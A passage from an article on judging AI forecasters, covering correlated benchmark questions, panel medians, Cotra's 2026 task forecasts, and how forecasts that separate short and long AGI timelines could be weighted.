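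But the questions were not independent. A language model that gets better at mathematics usually gets better at general knowledge and reading too. Epoch AI observes that scores on quite different benchmarks rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability. Anyone who underestimated that level in 2022 would have missed all four questions. If the four amount to a single question, the right ratio is closer to the typical ratio per question, about 2.8 to one (the fourth root of 65). The right ratio is somewhere between 2.8 to one and 65 to one, and 2.8 to one is only mild evidence.

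If the errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of ρ, an average over them is worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent questions, by a standard formula. Assuming a correlation of 0.7, the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are worth 5 ÷ 3.8, or about 1.3, independent questions. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind barely helps, because even a thousand would be worth only about 1.4.

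Todd's record is an example. He missed on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Millennium problem, mainly because, he says, he hadn't trusted the faster trend. He made that one mistake early in 2025 and repeated it in every forecast that depended on the trend, though he says he had corrected it by the end of the year. His revenue forecast, which may be too high, is better evidence of his skill as a forecaster than another benchmark forecast would be, because it could be wrong for a different reason.

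A large panel offers little protection against a mistake that its members share. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, because some people guessed too high and others too low, and their errors cancelled out. When nearly everyone guesses too low, the median is too low as well, whether the panel has 30 experts or 339.

### From next year's benchmark to the date of AGI

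The institute hopes to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. One could see who does best on questions for 2026 and 2027, then look at what those people expect for 2050. LEAP mixes near and distant dates partly for this purpose.

So far, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions has not shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on their predictions for 2025 as people who expected them later. Those who expected them later did slightly better, but the difference could easily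 be due to chance.

Forecasters can agree about benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, one of Mechanize's founders, has argued that AGI is decades away. As Epoch AI explains, a person can expect scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines if he thinks the tests measure only a small part of what a worker does, and this is a central difference between Erdil and Lifland. AI that has mastered FrontierMath problems, which have a single answer that a computer can check, may still be a long way from mastering most jobs, which have no such answer.

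A 94% score on FrontierMath doesn't refute Erdil, but it does count against anyone who expected long timelines because they thought benchmark scores would rise slowly. They ought to predict an earlier date or find another reason for keeping the one they have.

Panellists have somewhat raised their estimates of AI's impact. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the institute twice asked them to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. On that scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, which is reassuring because they had the most to correct. But the second survey came before the autumn's mathematics results, so it can't show how panellists responded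 to them.

In January 2026 Cotra listed five tasks she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave a 20% chance. By August, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI was reaching them 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, and was furthest ahead in mathematics. Several systems had got a perfect score at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad. But nobody had yet used AI to plan a wedding for a hundred guests from start to finish.

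She had also given a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. She declined to raise it mechanically because her tasks had to be easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Her caution was sensible. For the same reason, a set of forecasts chosen because they are easy to grade will make progress towards AGI look faster than it is.

A smaller lesson from her time-horizon forecast is that a forecaster can dismiss a good forecast too soon. In January she gave a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, and by early March she thought this was clearly too low. METR then moved to new, harder tasks, and the best public models reached 27 hours on them in November.

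### Weighting the record

To be fair to all these forecasters, a grader could start by grouping the questions by what drives them, with separate groups for benchmarks, revenue, employment, law and public opinion. Each group would get a single average score, so that someone who misjudged the pace of language models in 2025 would be penalized once and not once per benchmark. The grader would also need to record each forecast's date, since a week's difference was decisive for FrontierMath, and compare the forecast with a simple extension of the trend.

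How much a prediction should count towards trust in a forecaster's date for AGI depends on whether rival views predict different outcomes. Suppose one forecaster with short timelines and another with long ones both give a 90% chance that AI will reach a certain benchmark score. The result can't help us choose between them. Now suppose they are asked whether, by the end of 2028, AI agents will complete 80% of a sample of ordinary freelance projects to the client's satisfaction. The first says 70% and the second 20%. A yes would favour the first by 3.5 to one, and a no would favour the second by 2.7 to one. Ten such questions with outcomes that depend on different causes would be more useful than a hundred benchmark questions on which the forecasters agree.

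Revenue is the closest anyone has come to scoring such a question. It measures whether customers find AI useful enough to pay for, which people with long timelines tend to doubt. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict, but useful only at the slower rate sceptics predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, except on revenue, which grew faster than even the optimists expected. However, customers can pay a great deal for a tool that helps their staff but cannot replace them.

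More of the 2022 tournament's questions fall due in 2030 and will provide some medium-range evidence. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which would give a reader who trusted both groups equally beforehand almost no reason to trust one more than the other.
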